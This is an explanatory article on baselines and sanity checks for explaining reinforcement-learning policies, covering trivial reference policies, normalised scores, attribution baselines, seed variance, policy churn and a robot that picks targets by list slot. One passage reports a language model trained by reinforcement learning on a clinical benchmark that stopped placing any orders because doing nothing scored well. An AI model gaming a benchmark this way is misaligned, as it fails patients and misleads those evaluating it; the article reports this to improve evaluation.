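# Baselines and sanity checks for interpreting reinforcement learning policies

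## What it takes to explain a learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions work well. The agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, a driving simulator or the surroundings of a physical robot. At each time step the agent receives an observation (in an Atari game, the pixels on the screen), takes an action (a joystick move) and collects a reward, a number that the task's designers assign to the outcome. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. The policy is the rule that turns each observation into either a single action or a probability for every action. In deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network, and a person cannot read it off the network's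 weights.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the state-value V(s) as the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and the action-value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) as the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better that action is than what the agent would do on average. If V(s) is 50 and moving left has a Q-value of 51, the advantage of moving left is 1.

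The difference between how good a position is and how much better one move is than another matters when explaining an agent's choice. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports that a Pac-Man agent had Q-values around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. A Q-value of 50 mostly reflects a good position, so an explanation of it may show what makes the position good but not what makes left better than right. Huber and colleagues therefore scored explanations separately against the Q-value and the advantage.

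Three training algorithms are common in this field. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy and a state-value estimate together, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also trains a policy network to raise the return, but limits how much each update can change the policy.

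### Behaviour before reasons

An explanation of a policy gives a reason for something the policy does. If the behavior never happens, there is nothing to explain. If it happened only once, the reason may be a chance event in that episode (one run of the task from start to finish). If a policy that ignores the screen does the same thing just as often, an explanation based on what the network has learned to see is unnecessary, even if it fits the behavior well.

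Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers draw such stories from saliency maps, heatmaps of the input regions that most affect a network's output. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers and found further experimental evidence for only three. Some claims could not be tested, such as the remark that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form: a set of concepts is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the brick-breaking game Breakout, one such claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a half-finished tunnel through them, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. Researchers can check the last part without a heatmap, by watching how the paddle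 moves.

Atrey and colleagues describe behaviour in words, as aggregate actions over extended sequences of frames. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, turn it into a number. They define a behaviour measure as any function

m: Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the real numbers. A larger m(π) means that policy π exhibits the behaviour more strongly. A behaviour, on their account, consists of actions the agent tends to choose, recurs over many episodes, comes in degrees and has a limited scope, outside which the agent's actions are irrelevant to it. They give the case of a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. No single recommendation needs explaining, since the song is fine; only the rate is odd.

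Their measure of tailgating by a self-driving car is

m(π) = average, over observations o in D, of 1 − π(SLOWER | o)

Here D is a fixed collection of observations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead, and π(SLOWER | o) is the probability that the policy slows down. A value of 0 means that the car always slows down, and 1 means that it never does. The driving simulator in the same paper has five actions (LEFT, RIGHT, IDLE, FASTER, SLOWER), so a policy that picks among them at random slows down with probability 0.2 and scores 0.8. A trained policy that scores 0.8 therefore tailgates no more than a random one, and a policy that always chooses LEFT scores 1. The measure defines B, but we need a comparison to establish that B is remarkable.

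A second gap is that a high m on selected observations does not show that B occurs in play. Rachum and colleagues prefer measures of this form because D is fixed in advance, so anyone can compute m without running new episodes and can differentiate it with respect to the network's weights. But, as they acknowledge, a policy may never reach the situations in D, its output there may be arbitrary, and a measure of overtaking built on observations at 20 metres would underrate a policy that pulls out at 10 metres. Showing that B occurs in play requires counting it in recorded episodes.

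Such a record, with its variation and its comparison to simpler policies, is a behavioural baseline. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, made a partial one before they damaged an agent's network to learn what its parts do. They trained the agent on three control tasks with a cart or a pendulum, recorded the intact network's activity, actions and return, and rescaled each task so that the intact agent's return equalled 1. Switching off 30% of the first layer did not affect the return when the agent had to balance a pole, but usually lowered it when the agent had to swing a pole up. A few cuts raised the return, but with a single figure for the intact agent, it is hard to tell a real improvement from ordinary variation between episodes.

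### Three things called a baseline

Researchers use the word "baseline" for at least three kinds of comparison, and they can be careful about one while neglecting the others. A reference policy is a simple or known controller, such as one that acts at random, that they compare with the trained policy. A reference input is an altered observation, such as a black screen, that represents the absence of a feature when a method computes how much that feature mattered. A reference explanation is an uninformative explanation, such as a random heatmap, that they compare with a real one.

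Reference policies have been part of Atari research from the start. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released the standard Atari test suite in *The Arcade Learning Environment* and compared their learning agents with three trivial ones. Random picks a random action on every frame. Const repeats one action for the whole episode, and its score is that of the best single action for the game. Perturb plays one fixed action with probability 0.95 and otherwise acts at random. The researchers also recorded a human beginner on selected games.

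| Game | Random | Const | Perturb | Best learning agent | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 987 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 665 | 156 |
| Boxing | −1 | −25 | −10 | 44 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 6459 | 6087 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3365 | 820 |

In Asterix, the Const policy, which holds the joystick in one direction, beats the human beginner. The best learner scores more than three times as much as Random but only about one and a half times as much as Const. The hardest trivial policy to beat varies by game, so comparing an agent with Random alone can make it look better than it is. Across the suite, the learning agents beat the trivial policies in 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy was to do nothing, since an agent that doesn't play loses no points.

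The same problem appears in much more recent systems. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which a language model reads patient records and places an order if the protocol calls for one. An agent that finished immediately, without opening a record, passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks. Mantravadi and colleagues then trained a model on these tasks by reinforcement learning, and in fewer than 200 steps it was passing none of the tasks that required an order. Someone who saw only the passes could have concluded that the model had learned clinical restraint. After the tasks were rebalanced, the do-nothing agent passed 8.9%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) documents a similar fault in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks.

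If a trained power grid controller beats a do-nothing agent, its actions help, but it could be taking them for many reasons. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore claims too much when it recommends this comparison as a simple way to confirm that an agent learned the intended behaviour. The survey also describes a harder baseline, a greedy agent that simulates the network one step ahead and takes the action with the best immediate result. If a trained agent cannot beat the greedy one, there is little reason to describe its behaviour as long-range strategy.

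### Putting the comparison into a number

To compare results across games, researchers usually convert raw scores into a normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

If an agent scores 50, a random policy scores 10 and a human scores 110, the agent's human-normalized score is (50 − 10) / (110 − 10) = 0.4. This means the agent's improvement over random play is 40% of the human's. A score of 0 matches the random policy, 1 matches the human, and a negative score is worse than random.

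The normalised score depends heavily on whose scores are used as references. The customary Atari references come from the 2015 paper that introduced DQN, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them: −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a professional human tester in Pong, 1.7 and 30.5 in Breakout, and 68.4 and 42,054.7 in Seaquest. The best Seaquest learner in the table above scored 665 points, which gives a normalised score of 11.6 using that table's beginner and random policy, but 0.014 using the customary references. The random policy's own score is 108 in the table and 68.4 in the customary references because the test conditions differed.

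*GDI* (2021) argues that the usual human reference is far below the best human players, so a normalised score above 1 does not justify the word "superhuman". In Video Pinball, random play outscores the human reference, which makes the denominator negative, so *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) uses the denominator's absolute value to keep the sign of the score meaningful. Changing the game can also change the random score. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), therefore measured random play again in each altered version. They also show that an agent can earn a high score through a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany the right one during training, so a normalised score does not reveal how the agent earned it.

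A similar correction applies to methods that explain a network by fitting a simpler surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to imitate it. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) measures a surrogate's fidelity as the percentage of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. Suppose that a policy presses "right" in 95% of states and that a surrogate agrees with it in 96%. A majority-action baseline, which takes one line of code and always guesses "right", already agrees in 95%, so the surrogate removes only (0.96 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 20% of the baseline's error.

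In an extreme case, Qian and colleagues' A2C policy took a single action throughout the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, so every surrogate matched it trivially. They rightly set those results aside as uninformative. Counting the policy's actions would have exposed the problem before anyone fitted a tree. Agreement can mislead even when the policy varies its actions. On a moon-landing task, a decision tree agreed with the DQN policy in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, yet the tree earned 45.6% of the policy's return and the regression 198.4%. A few disagreements at critical moments can crash the lander. The regression was clearly not a faithful copy either, since its return was almost twice the policy's.

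### References inside the explanation

**Reference inputs** are easier to overlook because they are part of the method. To measure how much a feature mattered, a method has to compare the network's output with what the output would be if the feature were missing. A network has no way to leave a feature out, so the method uses a reference input to represent its absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the reference as the answer to "compared to what?" Common choices are a vector of zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data or a blurred copy of the image. The paper concludes that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that those assumptions should be stated alongside any heatmap.

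*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is zero. If the baseline also uses zero, to mean "absent", a method that weights each feature by its difference from the baseline assigns blood sugar no importance, even though the value would be fatal. For the same reason, such a method can never mark black pixels as important when the baseline is a black image. Black is a more natural choice in Atari games because it resembles most backgrounds, so filling an object with black roughly deletes it from the screen. Huber and colleagues used black for that reason, but they repeated their tests with random noise because the choice of fill can affect the result.

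**Reference explanations** guard against a different error, which is crediting an explanation for a score that an empty one would also get. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of heatmap for a medical image classifier still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after all of the network's learned parameters were replaced with random ones. Yet the top 10% of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Smooth maps have high cosine similarity whatever they depict. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a fixed random vector, which is perfectly stable because it ignores both the input and the model, satisfies three of the paper's four requirements for a reliable explanation.

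A random baseline should also match the real explanation in every respect except the one being tested. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, tests whether a labelled group of a language model's internal features carries a concept by comparing it with random groups that have the same number of features and the same spread over the network's layers, so that size alone cannot explain an effect.

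### What can distort an explanation

A behaviour, or a convincing picture of one, can have causes other than the reason an observer would give for it. A network's architecture and initial weights can favour certain actions before it has received any reward; *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) studies such networks. The action parameterisation, which is how the network's output becomes a button press or a motor command, can make some movements easier to produce than others. The training algorithm can be more likely to reach one solution than others with the same return. The reward function can reinforce something its designers did not intend. Two cues can occur together so regularly in training that nobody can tell from ordinary play which one the policy uses.

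## Repeated Atari runs: how stable the behaviour is

Training a network involves many random choices, such as its initial weights (which can themselves create preferences) and the actions the agent tries early on. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Training again with a different seed produces a different network, which often plays differently. An explanation of how one network plays may therefore apply only to that network or to any network the same training would produce, and finding out which requires repeated runs.

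Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured this spread on five Atari games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used A2C, PPO and ACKTR, a relative of A2C that computes its updates differently. For each algorithm and game, they trained ten networks, each from a different seed, then had each one play 100 games, for about 15,000 games in all.

In Breakout, scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The usual summary, a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, does not show this spread, because the standard error measures how precisely we know the mean, not how much scores vary between games. If the standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of the scores is about 3.2 × √1000, or 101 points.

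The A2C agents in Q\*bert averaged 2425.4 points, which was among their least common scores. Each network's scores fell into two clusters, with the mean in the gap between them. The ACKTR and PPO agents' scores did not form two clusters, so the game is probably not the cause. Scores in Space Invaders also formed two clusters, but only when Clary and colleagues pooled them across all seeds.

A made-up example shows why this matters for explanation. Suppose that half of an algorithm's games end early with 800 points and half go on to 4,000. The mean is 2,400, a score that no game produces. This could happen because every network plays both ways, or because five of the ten networks always score 800 and the other five always score 4,000. The pooled scores look identical, but we can separate the cases with

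total variance = average variance within a seed + variance of the seeds' averages

The variance (1,600²) is entirely within seeds if every network plays both ways, and entirely between seeds if each plays only one way. In the first case, we need to explain how short games differ from long ones. In the second, an explanation of one network is wrong for half of the others.

Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores for a few seeds. This adds little computation, since running a trained agent takes far less than training another. They also warn against choosing the network with the highest score, because that favours networks whose scores vary a lot. A researcher who explains the best of ten networks may be explaining one that scored well by luck.

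Similar scores do not guarantee similar play either. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah to run and started three of the resulting policies from the same position. One began with a small hop, one walked at first, and one made a medium-sized hop before a larger jump. An explanation of why the agent hops first would be false for the policy that walked.

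### From five seeds to a hundred

The problem was already well known for simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a running task, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. The paper reports one of the 126 possible splits, so the result shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do.

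Henderson and colleagues also varied the network. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO earned an average return of 2790 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Each update changed the larger network's policy about 33 times as much on average, so settings that suited the small network made the large one's updates far too big. On HalfCheetah, replacing the tanh activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) with ReLU raised one TRPO implementation's average return from 1939 to 3041. These results come from 2017 code with mostly default settings, and the best choice differed between algorithms and tasks. Still, they show that a behaviour may depend on design details that would never appear in an explanation in terms of the game.

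In June 2026, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated such experiments with 100 seeds per task. They trained PPO and SAC, another actor-critic method, on 59 simulated control tasks, and two methods that plan with a learned model, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, on 48 of them. They also compared DQN on five Atari games with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to it. Their measure of spread is

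spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

where the percentiles are taken over the runs. For tasks without a known range they used the highest and lowest returns observed. If returns can lie between 0 and 1,000, and the middle 90% of runs lie between 200 and 900, the spread is 70%.

On the 21 control tasks that all four methods could learn to some extent, the average spread was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. On Atari it was 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow. Each run's score is its average return over all of training, so some of the spread could reflect differences in how fast the runs learned. But over the last 500,000 of 50 million steps, the Atari spread was higher, at 24% for DQN and 21% for Rainbow, so slow starts cannot explain all of it.

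For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood used supervised learning to train image classifiers and an object detector on labelled examples, again with 100 seeds each. The spread never exceeded 5%, and no run failed. Accuracy and game return are different quantities, so the gap is only a rough guide to the difference in stability. The difference probably arises partly because a classifier gets the same data in every run, while an agent's early actions determine what it learns from later.

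The most worrying result for anyone explaining a policy comes from a task in which PPO had to swing up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed, with returns near 0, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. For example, if 70 runs have returns of 800 and 30 have returns of 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so the band runs from 193 to 927 and excludes all the failed runs.

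Tanaka and Mahmood list many possible causes of variation, including network design, training settings, randomness in the environment or in learning, and hardware, but they do not work out how much each contributes. They tested one remedy, normalising the activity inside the networks, which narrowed the spread for PPO but left SAC's mostly unchanged or larger, so the cause probably differs between algorithms. Some conclusions hold despite the variation. For example, on average over the five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile score was well above DQN's 95th.

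### Policy churn

The policy keeps changing even within a single run. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in a typical run of DQN on Atari, one update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

An update starts with a small batch of remembered moments, 32 in this case. For each one, the algorithm compares the network's Q-value for the action taken with a target computed from the reward and the next state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. But the network uses the same weights for every state, so the adjustment also alters Q-values for screens that were not in the batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the approximate size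 of this side effect. If the update trains on action a in state s, then for action b in another state u

change in Q(u, b) ≈ α · k · δ

Here α is the step size, δ is the error (target minus current estimate), and k is the dot product of the gradients of Q(u, b) and Q(s, a) with respect to the weights. k is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, k would be 0 and the update would change no other entry.

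Whether the preferred action flips depends on the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best Q-values. Suppose that left has a Q-value of 50.0 and right has 49.8, and that an update on other screens raises left by 0.1 and right by 0.4. The agent then switches to right, which leads by 50.2 to 50.1, although neither value changed by even 1%. If right had started at 45, the agent would still choose left after the same update.

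Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It persisted when they fixed the distribution of the training data and when they replaced the moving targets with returns actually obtained. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear one, and also fell when they used an algorithm that widens action gaps. Their best explanation is a combination of noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state.

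Much of the churn makes little difference to the score, since it continues at about 5% per update even after scores have levelled off. In Catch, a toy game with a falling ball, late churn occurred mostly in states where two or more actions tied for best. A heatmap may accurately show why the agent prefers left in such a state, but that preference could disappear at the next update.

Tang and Berseth found churn in PPO and other actor-critic methods too, and proposed a way to reduce it called CHAIN. At each step it draws a second batch that the main update does not use, and adds a penalty for changes in the network's outputs on it. For Q-values the penalty is

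λ · average of (Q now − Q before the previous update)²

where λ sets its strength. CHAIN reduced churn and raised the scores of a DQN variant on simplified Atari games. It also helped large networks: with layers four times the usual width, PPO's return on a four-legged walking task rose from 3014 to 4917.

Despite those gains, churn is not always harmful. Schaul and colleagues found that it makes an agent try different actions, and that performance often collapsed when they removed both churn and deliberate random exploration. CHAIN makes successive versions of one network more alike, but this does not by itself make different seeds agree. Hussing and colleagues address disagreement between seeds directly by making the policy more random wherever two estimates of the Q-value differ. On 18 control tasks, their method reduced the divergence between seeds about a hundredfold. The return did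 not fall with well-chosen settings, but the strictest settings lowered it by between 5% and somewhat over 10%.

### Checks before explaining

The first precaution is to choose one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and to identify it by algorithm, seed and number of updates. "The DQN agent for Breakout" is not specific enough if one more update can change the agent's highest-ranked action in a tenth of states.

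The next step is to run that checkpoint for many episodes. If a behaviour appears in 4 of 10 episodes, the standard error of the 40% rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. With 100 episodes, it falls to about 5 points. Repeated tests of one checkpoint also show how large a difference between seeds must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) applies this to robot arms that learn by imitation. For one type of policy, one seed succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and the other three in 27 or 28 each, yet at any given amount of training data the seeds differed no more than chance could explain. For another type, the seeds did differ by more than chance, in whether the arm started moving at all.

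Action agreement shows whether a preference lasts. Schaul and colleagues measure the disagreement between policies π and π′ in state s as

W = ½ · sum over actions a of |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

If one policy gives left, right and fire probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then W = 0.2 and the agreement is 0.8. Averaging the agreement over many states gives one figure for two neighbouring checkpoints or two seeds. The states should come from the play of all the policies compared, as in the measure that Hussing and colleagues use, and not from a fixed collection that the policies may never reach. As with surrogates, agreement needs a baseline, because two policies that independently press right in 95% of states and left in the rest already agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. States with a large action gap are worth reporting separately, since a disagreement there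 is more likely to affect the return.

An explanation should then cover only behaviour that recurs across runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single run can mislead. It compares two reward objectives using a "dependence gap", a score for judging whether a policy's reasoning is faithful. With three seeds, the objective that rewards accuracy gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, so three teams with one seed each could have published contradictory findings. Similarly, if saliency maps suggest that agents trained with two different algorithms attend to different objects, the maps should differ more between the algorithms than between seeds of one algorithm.

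A single checkpoint is the right thing to study when the aim is to explain the only network in use. For example, a company investigating why its delivery robot hit a wall needs to understand the network in that robot. Its weights no longer change, so churn has ended, and what another seed would have done is irrelevant to the accident. But the company cannot then claim that the algorithm, the reward or the task produces such behaviour, or that the explanation will hold after retraining.

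It also cannot claim that the features its network relies on are the ones the task requires. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks with different seeds to imitate the same optimal policy, and used formal verification to find those that took identical actions in every state relevant to the goal. Saliency methods still ranked the input features differently for these networks. The rankings average over all states in the training data, including some that the policies may never reach, so those states could account for part of the disagreement. The differences can still matter when the environment changes, because combinations of these networks performed better in altered environments than individual ones did.

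## A target-seeking robot that chooses by list position

A robot that earns reward for reaching targets and reliably drives to one of them may not be choosing the closest, though that is the natural explanation. Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Decision*, tested this explanation on a simulated robot and found that one trained policy went to whichever target came second in its observation, even when another was closer.

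The robot moves on an open plane. Its observation contains its own position and velocity, followed by three slots, one for each possible target. Each slot holds the target's horizontal and vertical distance from the robot and a flag for whether the target is still active. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units turns these numbers into an acceleration in each direction.

Wang and colleagues trained the network with PPO for 10 million steps on an adapted task from the simulator *VMAS* (2022). In the original task, several agents start at the same point and must eat all the food between them. The adapted version has one agent, two or three targets with equal probability, an arena 2 units wide and at most 200 steps per episode. The reward at each step is

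1, if the robot is within 0.1 of an active target
−(distance to the nearest target), otherwise

A robot 0.5 units from the nearest target therefore receives −0.5 on that step. Since delay reduces the total reward, Wang and colleagues treat going to the closest target as the optimal policy.

### Measuring a preference for a slot

They measured three statistics throughout training, each time running the policy from 200 random starting layouts. M1 is the proportion of runs in which the robot goes to the target that was closest at the start, so it should be 1 for an unbiased policy. M2 is how often the closest target is in each slot, and M3 is how often the robot first approaches the target in each slot. If M2 is even across the slots and M3 is not, the layouts cannot explain the robot's preference for certain slots.

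A policy that picks a target at random scores 1/2 on M1 with two targets and 1/3 with three, or about 0.42 overall. A policy that always goes to one slot would score about the same. An M1 of 0.6 would therefore be much closer to chance than to the ideal.

M1 is also an imperfect measure of bias, because the closest target is not always the best first choice when the robot can collect several in one episode. The fact that only active targets give the reward of 1 suggests that it can. Suppose that two targets lie 0.4 and 0.9 units to the left and a third lies 0.5 units to the right. If the robot starts with the closest target and collects both on the left first, it travels 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3 units. If it starts on the right, it travels 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 units, so it finishes sooner and incurs smaller distance penalties. Some of the shortfall in M1 could therefore be good planning. M3 is stronger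 evidence of bias, because good planning gives no reason to prefer the second slot.

| Training variant | Order of targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No speed limit | Fixed | Robot goes to the target in the second slot; training never corrects this |
| Speed limit of 0.3 m/s | Fixed | Bias partly corrected after 2 million steps |
| Shuffling | Random at every step | Bias reduced much more, but M1 still below 1 |

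Wang and colleagues plot the three statistics as curves and give no further values for them in the text.

### Why one slot wins

In a fully connected network, every input has its own weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, note that such networks have no built-in assumptions about the structure of their input except its size. The robot's network isn't built to treat the second and third slots as containing the same kind of thing, so it has to learn separately what to do with each.

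A much simpler controller shows the effect. Suppose that its sideways command is

command = 0.2 · (offset in slot 1) + 0.5 · (offset in slot 2)

With one target 1 unit to the right (+1) in slot 1 and another 1 unit to the left (−1) in slot 2, the command is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the robot goes left. If the targets swap slots, the command is +0.3 and the robot goes right, although neither target has moved. The order of the list would stop mattering only if the weights were equal, and random initial weights almost never are.

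The architecture makes it possible for the robot to prefer one slot, but Wang and colleagues report that which slot it prefers seemed to depend only on the random initialisation. A different seed could therefore produce a robot that goes to the first or third target instead. Bencomo and colleagues found that initial weights can also matter a great deal when networks learn a concept from five labelled images. Starting from random weights, a fully connected network reached 63.5% accuracy and a convolutional one, which is designed for images, reached 71.7%. With initial weights optimised on similar tasks, the figures rose to 82.3% and 84.2%, and most of the gap between the architectures disappeared.

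Training could in principle have removed the robot's preference, but the first version of the robot could cross the arena in about a dozen steps, so going to the wrong target reduced its return only slightly. Suppose the closest target is 0.4 units away, the one in the favoured slot is 0.6 away, and the robot covers 0.2 units per step. It arrives one step late, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the reward for arriving is 1% lower. A robot that covers 0.02 units per step arrives ten steps late, which lowers that reward by almost 10% and adds ten steps of distance penalties instead of one. PPO learns from noisy estimates of the return, and the noise can easily hide a 1% difference.

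### A speed limit and shuffling

This explains why a speed limit helped and why it is an unattractive remedy. The limit makes the robot worse at its job so that the mistake has worse consequences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it changes the robot's dynamics and would not carry over to other robots or environments.

Shuffling works differently, and its effect here depends on the order changing at every step. If the targets already appear at random places, shuffling their order once per episode changes nothing, because the second slot was already equally likely to hold any of them. A robot that follows the second slot can still drive straight to a target. When the order changes at every step, the same robot turns towards one target and then another, and may hover between them while it collects penalties. It can then lose the whole reward because of a slot preference that previously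 lost it only 1%.

Some doubt remains about how much of the improvement came from shuffling alone, because the paper's text and figure caption describe the runs differently. The text gives a speed limit of 0.3 m/s for the fixed-order run and describes the shuffled run as otherwise identical to the original setting. The caption gives limits of 0.1 m/s for the fixed-order run and 0.3 m/s for the shuffled run. If the caption is right, the shuffled run differs from the original in both shuffling and speed limit, and separating their effects would require a run with shuffling and no speed limit.

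Even after these efforts, the policy favored one target when targets were about equally far away. In symmetric layouts, it committed to the same target from the first step, and which one depended on the order of the list. Either target is equally good under the reward function, so training doesn't discourage this preference. But the dependence on list order rules out the explanation that the robot compares the two targets and finds one better.

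### What other controllers do with a tie

Wang and colleagues tested the policy and four other controllers in three layouts: two targets at equal distances, three at equal distances, and an asymmetric arrangement of three. They ran each controller 20 times in each layout, adding a little random noise to the robot's state at every step.

The potential field controller adds up the arrows from the robot to all the targets and moves in the resulting direction. A model predictive controller simulates the robot's motion several steps ahead, chooses the accelerations that best meet an objective, carries out the first acceleration and then plans again. In the first of its two versions, the objective is to minimise the sum of the squared distances to all targets. This version and the potential field controller both got stuck in the two-target layout and the asymmetric one. With targets at (5, 2) and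 (5, −2), for instance, the arrows cancel at (5, 0), which is also where the sum of squared distances is lowest.

Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to local minima caused by symmetry. But with equal weights on the targets, the sum of squared distances has only one minimum, at the targets' average position, whether or not the layout is symmetric. Minimizing this sum sends the robot to a place where there may be no target. The failures of these two controllers therefore show that averaging the targets is a bad rule, and outperforming them is not much of an achievement.

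The second model predictive controller is a better comparison. It replaces the sum with a soft minimum,

−τ · log(sum over targets of exp(−d²/τ))

where d is the distance to a target and τ sets how closely the formula approximates the true minimum. With τ = 1 and squared distances of 4 and 9, the result is 3.99, so the farther target hardly counts. This controller reached a target in every layout and split evenly between equidistant ones. The noise was evidently large enough to decide a tie when nothing in the controller favoured a side, which makes the learned policy's constant choice harder to dismiss as an accident of the test. The price was computing time: 245 milliseconds per step with two targets, against 0.57 for the learned policy.

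The remaining controller, which the paper proposes, is a neural dynamics model that gives each target an activity level. The robot moves in the average of the target directions, weighted by activity. Targets in similar directions strengthen each other's activity, and targets in opposite directions weaken it. From far away, two targets lie in nearly the same direction and the robot heads between them. As it approaches, the angle between them widens until this middle course becomes unstable and a small disturbance tips the robot towards one side. The controller chose equidistant targets about equally often and took only 0.09 milliseconds per step.

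Wang and colleagues propose this controller as a rival to the learned policy, so the comparison may depend on their choices. Every controller knew the targets' exact positions, and delaying the decision made the trip longer. They present the delay as an advantage because a camera sees distant targets poorly, but that reason does not apply when the positions are known. In a two-option version of the model, the tipping point cannot come before the directions to the targets are about 124° apart. For targets 5 metres ahead and 2 metres to either side, the robot must travel at least 6.2 metres, compared with 5.4 metres in a straight line.

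In the asymmetric layout, Wang and colleagues define the desirable behaviour as a preference for the side with more targets, which their model showed in every run. The learned policy and the soft-minimum controller went to the targets closer to the start, as their objectives require. This does not undermine the finding about slots, which comes from a separate analysis of the learned policy. Wang and colleagues also tried harder to repair that policy than they had to, given that it competed with their own model.

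### The reordering test

The general test is simple. If x is the observation, f the policy and P any reordering of the target slots, then

f(Px) = f(x)

Three targets can be listed in six orders, so a researcher can take states from recorded play, compute the movement command for each order and report the largest difference between commands. Each target's offsets and flag must move together when the list is reordered, while the robot's own position and velocity stay where they are. This requires no training and no new episodes. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise requires that the order of the surrounding vehicles in the list not affect a car's driving decision.

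How much a difference in output matters depends on how the policy chooses its action. Many policies output a score, called a logit, for each option and convert the scores into probabilities. With two options, the probability of the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the first logit minus the second. A gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%. If the policy samples its actions, this preference is almost invisible. If it always takes the top action, it chooses the first option 100% of the time. The same network can therefore look nearly unbiased during training, when PPO samples, and completely biased in a test that switches sampling off.

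Counting choices also requires enough runs. In 100 runs with an even chance of each side, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A count of 65 is three standard deviations from an even split, and chance alone would produce a result this uneven less than once in 250 experiments. Detecting the 52.5% preference at three standard deviations would take about 3,600 runs. With 20 runs, the standard deviation is 2.2, so a split of 13 to 7 could easily occur by chance. Wang and colleagues' even splits rule out a strong preference but not a moderate one.

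The trials should also vary the slot order and the layout separately. Suppose the robot goes left in 65 of 100 runs when the left target is in slot 1. If it still goes left about 65 times after the targets swap slots, it prefers the left side. If it now goes left about 35 times, it prefers slot 1. A robot that prefers a place, as some maze agents do, would pass the reordering test.

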